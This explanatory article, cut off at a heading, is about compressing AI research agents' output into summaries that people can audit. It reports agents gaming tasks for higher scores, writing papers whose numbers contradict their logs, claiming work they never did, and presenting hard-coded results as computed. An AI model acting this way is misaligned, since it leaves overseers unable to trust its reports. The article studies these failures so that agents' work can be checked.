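# Compressing AI research output into summaries humans can audit

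## What AI research agents produce and why people read summaries of it

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, codes and runs them, and writes up the results, with little or no human help. It uses the same kind of model as ChatGPT and Claude. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model into an agent by repeatedly passing its commands to a computer and returning the output until the model stops. Language-model systems have written complete papers since 2024, as Gusev and Bernal Neira note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). As of late 2026, agents do a good deal of the daily experimental work inside AI companies, and anyone with a subscription can set a group of them to work on a research field.

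People who oversee AI research agents rarely read everything the agents produce. They read a summary, usually also written by an AI, and use it to decide what to believe and what to do next. Auditing the summary means checking whether the underlying work supports it.

### One agent, from question to report

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model lie less. A researcher gives the agent the question, some earlier papers and code, and a computing budget. The agent reads the papers and writes a plan: train a hundred small models, fifty in the ordinary way and fifty with the new method. Each of these is a run, meaning one execution of an experiment, with its own settings, random seed and results. (The seed is a number that fixes the chance parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers repeat an experiment with different seeds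 to see how much of a result is luck.)

The agent then writes the scripts. One trains a model. Another runs that model through 500 test conversations where lying would earn it a reward, and has a second language model label each conversation as a lie, an honest answer or a refusal. The agent starts the hundred runs, restarts any that crash, averages the results, draws the charts and writes a report.

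The record is everything saved while the agent works: the log of its actions, the code, the settings, the output of each run and the result files. A summary is any shorter account of the record that a person reads in its place. Summaries consist of claims. A claim is one checkable statement about, for example, a number, an action taken or an outcome.

It matters who or what wrote each piece. The harness writes the action log, adding an entry whenever the model issues a command or edits a file. The agent can't control what the log records as long as the log is stored where the agent can't edit it. This isn't guaranteed, since Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, gave their agents full access to the machine they ran on. The agent writes the plan, the code, the notes and the entire report.

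Run logs and result files fall in between. A program writes them automatically, but the agent wrote that program. If the testing script never saves refusals, no result file will contain them. If the script prints a fixed number where it should have computed one, the log will contain that number, and it will look the same as a computed one.

Agents can even write the checks on their own work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and submit a paper, its code and its execution logs. One agent built a completion checker that showed 41 of 41 runs done. The checker took its list of runs from the schedule, which left out four other runs in the agent's original plan.

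### How much there is to read

The 135 papers in that benchmark took about 1,943 hours to generate, or about 14 hours each. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents turned existing mouse-brain results into leads for laboratory tests in about half an hour, and experts then evaluated a sample of the reports.

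Even a small team can use AI agents to produce more research than it can easily review. Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, paid $800 a month for four subscriptions and told groups of agents to make progress in areas such as optimization theory and thermodynamics. Within the first day of one effort, the agents had written more notes than the two could read in a week. After a few weeks, the drafts came to 1,699 pages. Counting work that existed only as notes, the agents had produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programs. The researchers estimated that a full review would take them months.

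The volume is harder to see inside AI companies, but they publish some measures of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that as of mid-August, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI published a second report in November. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the average researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Agents finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although researchers had also changed which tasks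 they delegated.

Runtime measures activity, and some of that activity produces poor work. OpenAI's own researchers complained of "AI slop". But someone still has to read the output, at least until they have found out whether it is good.

Researchers increasingly use agents to monitor experiments while they run. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring runs among the uses that grew notably during 2026, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the agents' success rate at this job. A researcher who delegates the monitoring learns that a run has gone wrong when an agent flags it.

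We can estimate how long one person would take to read the whole record of the hundred runs by making some round, modest assumptions. A token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, is roughly three quarters of a word. The agent takes 4,000 steps over the whole project, and each step adds 500 tokens to the action log. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the median number of steps per paper ranged from 261 for one agent to 4,409 for another, partly because different harnesses count steps differently. Each run also produces 10,000 tokens of logs and results, and each test conversation is 300 words long. The person reads 250 words a minute, which is a normal pace for ordinary prose and a fast one for log files.

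| Part of the record | Assumed size | Words | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | 4,000 steps × 500 tokens | 1.5 million | 100 |
| Run logs and result files | 100 runs × 10,000 tokens | 0.75 million | 50 |
| Test conversations | 100 runs × 500 conversations × 300 words | 15 million | 1,000 |
| Total | | 17.25 million | 1,150 |

Reading all of the output would take about 38 weeks at six hours a day, five days a week. Without the test conversations, it would take five weeks. A 5,000-word report takes twenty minutes. Even if these assumptions were off several-fold in either direction, the person would still choose the report.

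A sensible reader would read a sample. Reading one conversation in a hundred takes ten hours, which is feasible, and quickly reveals any fault that runs through all the conversations. But if a fault is confined to a single run, someone who picks five of the hundred runs at random and reads them in full has a 95% chance of missing it.

Other AI systems can also do the reading, and much faster. Lee and colleagues' automated grading of all 135 papers took about 63 hours, while producing them took 1,943 hours. But the grader returns only verdicts, so a person who relies on those is reading another summary.

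Scientists have always read summaries. A journal article is one, and almost nobody asks for the lab notebooks. But Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work before reviewers take a second look. A scientist who spent months on an experiment knows which runs failed and which number looked odd. If an agent did the experiment overnight, the human whose name is on it may know only what they read in the report, in which case the author's check hasn't happened. The checking people do is already using up some of the time AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those for whom AI frees up time lose over a quarter of that time to checking what it produced.

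### Why alignment research depends on it

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to tell whether they do. AI laboratories hope to hand much of it to agents. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety or alignment research. People disagree about whether this is a good idea, partly because the agents would be reporting on systems much like themselves. People would still have to decide which of the agents' findings to believe. In OpenAI's account, people also still judge which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

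Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial in which nine copies of Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Humans may one day have to guide systems more capable than themselves in much the same way. Each copy had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for its code and a server that returned a score for each idea. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

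Some of the agents' other high scores came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task that asked whether a piece of code was correct, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but it had to examine the agents' methods because the scores alone were not enough to detect them. When Anthropic tried the agents' best legitimate method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. A summary reading "0.97, against a human baseline of 0.23" would have been true, but a reader would have expected the method to work better in production than it did.

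Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Without such a score, a person has to rely more on the agent's written account of what it did and what it thinks the results mean. The company expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and it wants humans to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. The laboratory with the hundred runs has to decide whether to train its next model with the new method. If the summary is wrong, the laboratory may believe it fixed the problem and release a model that lies as often as the last one.

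### Reports, claim lists and dashboards

A summary of the hundred runs could take three forms. A report is continuous prose with tables and charts, usually laid out like a scientific paper. A claim list breaks the findings into separate statements ("the fifty runs with the new method had an average lie rate of 24%"), ideally each with a pointer to its evidence. A dashboard is a screen of charts and figures drawn from the result files, often updated while the runs are still going. It might have one row per run, showing the run's status and lie rate. Laboratories combine these forms freely, and each can go wrong in several different ways.

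Suppose the record contains fifty ordinary runs, in which the models lied in 30% of test conversations on average, and fifty runs with the new method, in which they lied in 24%. The new method looks like a modest success.

A summary is false if it gives the second figure as 14%, because averaging the result files produces a different number. A summary can also be false about actions. For example, it might state that a different model double-checked every label when the action log contains no such step.

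A summary can also mislead by omission, even if every figure in it is correct. Suppose models trained with the new method refuse to answer in 20% of conversations, ordinary models refuse in 4%, and the report never mentions refusals. In 500 conversations, an ordinary model gives 480 answers, of which 150 (31%) are lies. A model trained with the new method gives 400 answers, of which 120 (30%) are lies. Nearly all of the drop in lies comes from the models refusing more often. Every summary leaves things out, but this omission is material because correcting it would change the reader's conclusion.

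Selective reporting concerns how results were chosen for the summary. Suppose an agent runs a new method fifty times. Some seeds do better than others by luck, so the ten best runs average a 12% lie rate and the other forty average 27%. If the agent writes that "across ten runs, the method cut the lie rate from 30% to 12%" and does not say how it picked the ten, each number is correct but the summary greatly overstates the improvement. If it had picked ten runs at random and said so, the summary would have left out just as many runs, but the reported average would probably have been near 24%, the average for all fifty.

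A report that gives 24%, covers the refusals and includes all fifty runs is still untraceable if it does not say which files or script the figure came from. In this example, the project folder holds two versions of the scoring script, one yielding 24% and the other 27%, and nothing shows which the agent meant to be final. The reported figure is correct, but a reader cannot establish that without redoing the analysis.

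Finally, the agent might fix all of those problems and produce a 200-page report that is accurate and complete, with every number linked to its source. But the report identifies each run by a string like "r037_s2_b" and puts the refusal rates in the ninth of fourteen appendices. The head of the laboratory has an hour to read it before a meeting where she must decide about the next model, and after that hour she still can't tell whether the method works.

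## How many experiments are reduced to a report, a claim list or a dashboard

The record of the hundred runs is about 17 million words long, and the head of the laboratory has time to read a report of 5,000, so the report must be about 3,450 times shorter than the record. Developers of research agents have found several ways to shorten the text this much, and each loses different information.

### Summaries of summaries

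Most language models can't read the whole record at one time and write a report from it, because its 17 million words are about 23 million tokens. Recursive summarization gets around this limit. A program cuts the text into pieces, a model summarizes each piece, and the program joins the summaries and cuts the result into pieces again. The cycle repeats until only one summary remains.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used this method on whole novels. The OpenAI team used versions of GPT-3 that could read 2,048 tokens at once, while the books they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. Their program split a book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group in at most 192 tokens.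 Two more rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book in at most 384 tokens. To help the model follow the plot, the program also showed it the summaries of earlier passages.

Each round generally cut the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. At those rates, the laboratory's record would need four or five rounds.

OpenAI wanted a way for people to supervise work they couldn't check directly. Its graders judged one summarizing step at a time, so they only had to read the few pages that went into that step. Grading a summary of a whole book would have meant reading the book, which would have made each grade over 50 times more expensive. But because graders compared each summary only with the text it was made from, they could miss earlier omissions. If a first-round summary left out a death, a second-round summary based on it could leave out the death too and still get full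 marks.

The final summaries scored lower than any of the individual steps because they contained the errors of all of them. Today's models write much better summaries than GPT-3 did, but some of the errors came from cutting the books into pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter, which the model hadn't read, makes it clear that the request is for a dance. Moving the cuts also changed the final summary noticeably.

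Wu and colleagues also describe how summaries can lose details that matter only in combination, such as small signs of growing resentment between two characters. Each sign is too minor for a chapter summary, so the resentment never reaches the final summary. This can also happen with experiments. Suppose that in each run with the new method, the labeling model can't classify fifteen conversations, and the script counts them as honest. In the ordinary runs this almost never happens. Fifteen conversations are 3% of a run, so a short summary could reasonably omit them. But the new method's advantage is only six percentage points, so half of it would disappear if all the unclassified conversations were dishonest.

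Anthropic has since applied the method to the logs of an AI agent. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company looks for people who misuse Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model first reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, assessing possible harms and citing representative interactions.

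Anthropic added the second level because some misuse can't be detected from a single interaction. A request to click a button could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. So recursive summarization can also bring scattered details together, provided the first level keeps the right ones. Anthropic's designers knew that intentions and outcomes would matter and asked for both in every summary. If the laboratory's summaries had included a line for undecided conversations, the next level would have received that number from all fifty. Designers don't have to foresee everything, though, since Anthropic's system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover.

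Anthropic's staff compared first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether the user was doing harm. Second-level summaries were harder to grade because they contain broader inferences. When one suggested a violation and the reviewer agreed, the reviewer read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model could cite only the examples that fit its conclusion. But a summary that wrongly made a user look harmless wouldn't trigger this check.

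### How much survives four levels

If each level of summarizing keeps an important caveat with probability *p*, the caveat survives *n* levels with probability *p*^*n*. After four levels, 41% of important caveats survive if each level keeps 80% of them, 66% if each keeps 90%, and 92% if each keeps 98%. Anthropic's 98% isn't quite this per-level rate, because its raters judged whole summaries, for one purpose and at one level.

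This calculation assumes that a caveat's chance of surviving each level doesn't depend on what kind of caveat it is or on its having survived the levels below. That is often false, because the same model usually writes the summaries at every level and tends to drop the same kinds of caveat each time. If a model always drops one kind that it rates as unimportant, which makes up a tenth of all caveats, and always keeps the rest, a caveat picked at random has a 0.9 chance of surviving the first level and the same 0.9 chance of surviving all four.

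On average that is better than 0.66, but repeating the process no longer helps. If the losses were independent, summarizing the record twice from scratch would give an 88% chance that at least one final report contained the caveat. But if the model tends to drop certain caveats, the second report will lack the same ones as the first. Using a different model the second time would help only if it tended to drop different ones.

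A caveat's chance of being kept can also fall at higher levels of summary. A caveat about one run shares that run's summary with few other findings, but in the final report it competes for space with everything the agents found in all hundred runs. If its chances of being kept at the four levels were 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, it would reach the reader only about 30% of the time.

Repeated faults are usually more likely to be reported. If a fault turns up in fifty runs, any of the fifty first-level summaries might include it. The undecided conversations are an exception because every summary leaves them out for the same reason.

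### A running memory

Recursive summarization is easiest when the work is finished. An agent in the middle of a project also needs a summary, because it has to choose the next experiment and can't reread everything it has done. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that updates its summary as it works.

The system works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. A director agent sends queries, one at a time, to other agents. Most go to an execution agent, which writes and runs code, saves the results and returns a short query report. The director uses this report to choose the next query but does not receive the commands and output behind it. A round is usually limited to 10 or 25 queries, depending on the project. If the director's conversation gets too long, a model replaces the earlier part with a summary. The round ends with a round report.

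Three more agents then add the round report to a memory report, which covers the whole project so far:

1. The integrator merges the two reports and tries to keep every data point and technical detail.
2. The analyzer marks passages that could be shorter and rates the risk of losing detail in each as low, medium or high.
3. The refiner makes only the low-risk cuts.

The next round begins with a fresh conversation and the new memory report. Queen and colleagues divided the job this way because a single agent that merges, judges and rewrites all at once tends to drop details and overgeneralize.

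They have good reason to cut cautiously, because old findings go through this process repeatedly. One astronomer used the system for 16 rounds, in which it trained 190 model configurations. A finding from the first round had to survive 15 later updates. If each update kept a detail with probability 0.9, only 21% of the first-round details would remain at the end, compared with 86% at a probability of 0.99. Cutting so little makes the memory report longer, which takes up more of the director's attention and the scientist's time. The team did not run comprehensive tests of the system's separate parts, citing the expense, so it's unclear how much more detail the three-agent arrangement preserves than a simpler one would.

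Everything the director doesn't see remains on disk. The system saves its full state at every query, tracks each version of the code, and keeps the report from before and after each memory update. Anyone can compare the two reports to see what an update removed.

A person who reads only the memory report will mostly miss how the agents implemented their analyses, since the system keeps its notes on code elsewhere. In a genetics project, the agent used the first letters of gene names to identify families of related genes. It put every gene whose name starts with "CD" into one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. The researchers found the error afterwards with help from audit agents, which search the saved record.

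Omissions in a running memory can do more damage than omissions in a final report. Between rounds, a scientist can read the memory report and choose or rewrite the next hypothesis. In automatic mode, an agent uses the same report to choose the hypothesis. If the report omits a failed experiment, the system may run it again. If it omits a promising anomaly, the follow-up experiments may never be run, and their results will then be missing from every later summary.

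### Five attempts and one verdict

Agents given the same instructions twice often write different code and get different results. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) therefore tried every idea five times and summarized the five outcomes together.

The system turns an idea into a detailed plan. An agent then makes five separate attempts to write and debug the code, each from scratch. For every attempt that finishes, a model writes a full report and a short summary, which states whether the results support the hypothesis, reject it or are inconclusive. In the last step, called a meta-analysis, a model reads the short summaries, but not the code, logs or full reports, and writes one verdict on the idea.

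Jansen and colleagues sorted the outcomes by a simple rule. They called an idea's results consistent if at least four of the five attempts supported the hypothesis, or at least four rejected it. The results were limited if no more than two attempts finished, and mixed in all other cases. This matters because only 41% of attempts finished successfully. If each attempt had an independent 41% chance, about two thirds of ideas would end up with limited results, and the meta-analysis would have at most two results to compare. (In practice, attempts at a difficult idea probably tend to fail together.)

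The team tested 50 ideas in 250 attempts, and the system flagged 19 ideas as discoveries worth a person's attention. One interesting attempt out of five was enough to flag an idea, which risks judging ideas by their best run. Three outside researchers then rated the system's papers about these 19 ideas for soundness and novelty. A majority of the reviewers passed 13 of the 19.

One of the paper's authors then examined the code and logs for those 13 and reran the experiments with more samples. Only six of the 19 claimed discoveries survived all the human checking. Three of the effects vanished in the larger reruns, although all three outside reviewers had rated each of those papers as sound. In another case, the system reported that an agent did better when it checked its map of the environment before using it. The code built the map, but that agent and the one it was compared with both picked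 their actions at random and never used a map.

These numbers come from agents that ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents make such mistakes. Still, a reader could tell little from the papers alone. Seven discoveries that looked acceptable in the papers failed once someone read the code and repeated the work.

Five attempts also can't reveal a mistake they all share, and they all use the same plan and model. If the plan compares a new agent with one that acts at random, the new agent will probably win every time, and the meta-analysis will show a consistent result. By the team's count, six of the rejected discoveries had a baseline or a model that was too simple. Repetition is more useful against accidents, such as a bug in one attempt's code or an unlucky sample. Even then, the attempts need enough samples, or noise may look like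 an effect in several small experiments.

### Claim lists

Most of the methods so far produce prose, which is hard to check. Parkinson (2026), in *Writing science that humans and machines can read*, points out that scientific papers are narratives with selective emphasis, and that abstracts lean toward headline results. She proposes that every paper come with a structured summary of what the researchers studied, how they tested it and the main numerical results, with links to the data. A language model would write the first draft, and the researchers would correct it.

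A claim list goes further and gives up the narrative altogether. Suppose the laboratory's agent writes, "The new method reduced lying from 30% to 24% without making the models less helpful." A claim list would split the sentence into at least three claims:

- The fifty ordinary runs had an average lie rate of 30%.
- The fifty runs with the new method had an average lie rate of 24%.
- Models trained with the new method were as helpful as ordinary models.

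The first two claims have numbers that someone can recompute. The third has none, and a reader who asks for one will learn that the agent never measured helpfulness. In the original sentence, the measured result makes the unmeasured claim look more credible than it should.

Because the claims in a claim list are separate, different people or programs can check them and give a verdict on each. Queen and colleagues used this format to test audit agents. They extracted 50 claims from each system's final report, and the auditor had to label each one supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

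A list taken from a report can't contain anything the report left out. If the agent never mentioned refusals, a checker can confirm every claim and still not learn about the refusals. An agent could instead write the list directly from the record, but it would still have to choose among thousands of possible claims.

Splitting a finding into separate claims can also create errors. "The method reduced lying in short conversations but not in long ones" is fair, but its first half is misleading on its own. Parkinson led a project that used language models to extract information from papers about pesticides and bees. When a paper contained several experiments, the models often failed to match methods with the right findings. They also confused species the researchers had tested with species the paper only mentioned. A list made this way could contain only real numbers and real methods but combine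 them incorrectly. Her remedy is to have the authors check it, but the human author of an agent's paper may not know the work well enough to do that.

A claim list gives every claim the same weight. If 48 of 50 claims are correct, the report may seem 96% reliable, but its conclusion could depend on the other two. Someone has to state which claims support which conclusions, and that brings back some of the narrative the list removed.

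### Dashboards and score curves

A dashboard contains almost no sentences. Its numbers come straight from the result files, so no language model can misquote them, although the program that displays them may have bugs. The most compressed dashboard is a score curve with one point for each experiment.

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, published a well-known example, autoresearch, in March 2026. It is a 630-line script in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent gets a training script and a fixed computing budget, typically five minutes per experiment. It changes the script, trains the model and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it returns to the previous version and tries something else.

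The score, validation bits per byte, measures how well the trained model predicts text that it didn't see in training. A lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so the agent can change the model's design and still compare scores fairly. Garry's List quotes Karpathy as saying that every dot in the resulting chart is a complete five-minute training run. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training.

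A person can take in a chart of 700 experiments in a few seconds, which is impossible with 700 reports. The chart shows whether the agent is still making progress, how often it succeeds and when it last found an improvement. This works because Karpathy chose a task where one number captures nearly everything he wanted to know, and because every run had the same five-minute limit. Scores from different computers aren't comparable, though, since a faster machine does more training in that time.

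The chart doesn't show what the agent changed or why the change helped. The project's log adds a short description of each experiment and whether the agent kept it, but a reader has to open the code to see what the change did. The chart also doesn't show whether an improvement after five minutes would last through longer training or carry over to a larger model. Karpathy had to test that separately. He applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which then took 11% less time to train, according to Fortune.

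A single score also does little to expose agents that find a shortcut. Anthropic disqualified some entries in its trial of automated alignment researchers, but on a chart they would have looked like a few more good results.

A dashboard for the hundred runs could add columns for refusals and undecided conversations. The head of the laboratory would then notice the rise in refusals at once. But somebody has to think of the columns first, and the testing script has to save the data for them. A running average can also hide problems, so a good dashboard lets the reader see individual runs. If one of the fifty had a lie rate of 90%, it would raise the average by little more than a percentage point, but it would stand out in a list.

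### Which questions each form can answer

The head of the laboratory has several questions about the hundred runs, and no single form answers all of them.

| Form | What she can find out quickly | What she would still have to look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Report built from summaries of summaries | The main findings and the agent's explanation of them | Caveats that dropped out at a lower level |
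| Running memory report | What the agent has tried so far and what it concluded | How it carried out each analysis |
| Verdict on repeated attempts | Whether separate attempts agreed | Mistakes that all the attempts share |
| Claim list | Exactly which statements she would have to believe | Findings that are not on the list, and how much each claim matters |
| Dashboard or score curve | Which runs finished, and which had unusual scores | Why a run scored well, and anything the program didn't measure |

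She could also keep the intermediate summaries and check those before turning to the full record. Wu and colleagues tested something similar by having a separate model answer questions about books and film scripts, then scoring how closely its answers matched the correct ones. The model scored 18.5 with only the final summary and 21.0 with the summaries from one level below, which contained answers that the last round of compression had removed.

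## Faithfulness: whether the record supports what the summary says

Compression can distort the claims that remain in a summary. A summary is faithful if the record supports every claim in it. A number is supported if it comes from the experiment, metric and runs that the sentence describes, allowing for rounding and simple arithmetic. An action is supported if the log or the code shows the agent doing it. A conclusion is supported if the results cover its full scope.

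### Faithful but false

A faithful summary can still be wrong about the world. Suppose the new training method teaches models to mislead people with statements that are technically true, and the labeling model counts those statements as honest. The average lie rate in the result files is 24%, but the models deceive people as often as before. An agent that reports the 24% figure is faithfully summarizing a flawed experiment.

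A claim can also be true but unfaithful. The agent might write that the method works on large models when it trained only small ones. Even if a later test on a large model shows that the agent was right, the reader had no evidence for the claim at the time, and the agent's next guess may be wrong.

Faithfulness is usually easier to check than truth. Anyone with the record can compare it with the report, while finding out whether a result is true may require a better experiment. Faithfulness also makes flaws easier to find. If the report accurately describes how the labeling model decided what was a lie, an expert may notice the loophole without opening the files.

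Checking faithfulness still requires reading the code that produced the result files, because a script can print a hard-coded number without running an experiment.

### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

The report on the hundred runs could be unfaithful in at least four ways:

- Fabrication: the agent reports a 22% lie rate on a second set of test conversations, but it never ran a second set.
- Misattribution: the agent reports that models trained with the new method refuse to answer in 4% of conversations. That is the refusal rate of the ordinary models. The correct figure is 20%.
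- Paper-code mismatch: the agent writes that the labeling model judged each conversation three times and the majority decided. The code asks it once.
- Overgeneralization: the agent writes that the method "makes language models more honest", but it tested the method on fifty small models and 500 conversations.

The head of the laboratory couldn't tell from the report alone that any of these claims was wrong. The misattributed 4% could be more harmful than a fabricated number, because it would hide the refusals that explain nearly all of the improvement. But it would be easy to correct, because the right number is in the files.

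### Nine agents and 135 papers

Lee and colleagues measured how often agents' papers have such problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One scientist wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its output failed. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups, so there was no answer key, and they instead described what a successful paper would have to contain. An AI drafted the task descriptions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits.

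Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description with rules of conduct, including that every number in the agent's own paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had internet access, no time limit and, for the six problems that needed them, eight powerful graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the program restarted it and prompted it to review its work, for up to five rounds.

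An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then examined each paper with its code and logs and assessed it against a list of integrity criteria, such as whether the paper's numbers matched the logs. The judge did this four times for every paper. A paper met a criterion only if at least three of the four verdicts were favorable, and it had to meet every criterion to pass the integrity check.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. Among these, 90 didn't match their code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

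| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers that passed (of 15) | Paper-code mismatch | Numbers contradicting evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
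| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The judge also graded the papers on completeness and on the scientists' own standards. Only one paper was both complete and free of integrity failures, and none fully met the scientists' standards.

A paper can fail without being false throughout. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalyzed all the judge's verdicts and counted 2,376 on individual integrity criteria, of which 469, or one in five, were failures. Each paper was judged on about 18 criteria. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 18 in only 15% of its papers.

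The strict pass threshold explains some of the failures, but only for the three best agents. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the integrity criteria, GPT-6 Astra would have 13 passing papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have nine each. The other six agents would still have no passing papers.

The failures also vary in seriousness. In the judge's explanations, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper that claimed 400 epochs of training (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320. Another agent claimed ten seeds after running nine, and a third described a term in its physical model that the final simulation never applied. The total of 90 mismatches includes both errors that would rarely change a conclusion, such as the missing seed, and errors that easily could, such as the missing term.

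Blatant cheating was rare. The judge found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in just two of the 135 papers, and papers failed only 1% of the criteria on hard-coded values. But they failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether its numbers could be traced to the logs.

Poor self-checking probably accounts for many of the failures. Lee and colleagues read the logs behind 64 of the papers and found that in 58, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite contrary evidence. The checker that reported 41 of 41 runs complete is one example. An agent that relies on such a check will write that the work is finished, making a false claim without deliberate fabrication.

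There are some reasons to doubt the exact totals. GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with everyone else's. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a Claude-based judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, although it also rated OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human scientists, but asked them whether papers met their goals, what weaknesses the papers had and how good the science was. Those questions don't test whether the judge was right about mismatches between a paper and its logs.

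### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a number in a paper has no support, the agent may have invented it or taken it from the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's papers. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files. A second annotator independently labeled 48 of the numbers, and the two agreed on 45.

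Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The record supported 158 of the rest and didn't support the other 53. The annotators found 47 of those 53 in the agent's files, but only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, or as a different statistic. They couldn't find the other six.

The sample overrepresented claims that an automatic number checker had already confirmed. After weighting the claims to correct for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged elsewhere.

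These numbers fell into several recurring patterns:

- An agent reported 0.045 as the average error of its method. The matching entry was a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, and it came from a different run.
- An agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the baseline had earned that score.
- An agent reported the result of one seed as the average over three.
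- An agent reported an error of 0.144 for a control condition. The value came from a different arm of the experiment.
- An agent reported a result of 0.1000 that appeared in the files only as a configuration setting.

A summary can easily reverse a finding by attaching a score to the wrong method. If it puts a baseline's score beside the name of the new method, a reader will credit the new method with the baseline's performance.

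Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't call the six missing numbers fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, and others appeared to be quantities that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. The rest had no candidate source, but the files alone can't prove that the agent never computed them.

An agent can honestly report a number that appears in none of the result files. In the case of the hundred runs, the agent might write that the new method cut lying by a fifth. No result file will contain "20%", because the files contain only lie rates, but the drop from 30% to 24% is a fifth, so the record supports the claim. To establish fabrication, someone would have to show that the agent never produced the result, for example with a complete action log that contains no such experiment.

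Finding a number in an unrelated part of the record doesn't prove misattribution either. One agent reported that a quantum method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain type, and the matching entry recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent probably didn't copy the figure from there. It may have calculated the number without saving it, or made it up.

Coincidences like this are common because agents save so many numbers. To test this, the researchers added seven to the last digit of 1,351 reported numbers, which should have made them wrong, but about 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the agent's files. If agents often invented plausible numbers, most of those would probably appear in the files too, and the annotators would have labeled them as belonging elsewhere. So the split of 47 to 6 is weaker evidence against fabrication than it looks. The best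 evidence for misattribution is cases where the entry closely resembles the claim, such as when the baseline's score is reported as the new method's.

A reader who finds a number from the summary in the files has learned very little until they check what it measures.

### Claims broader than the evidence

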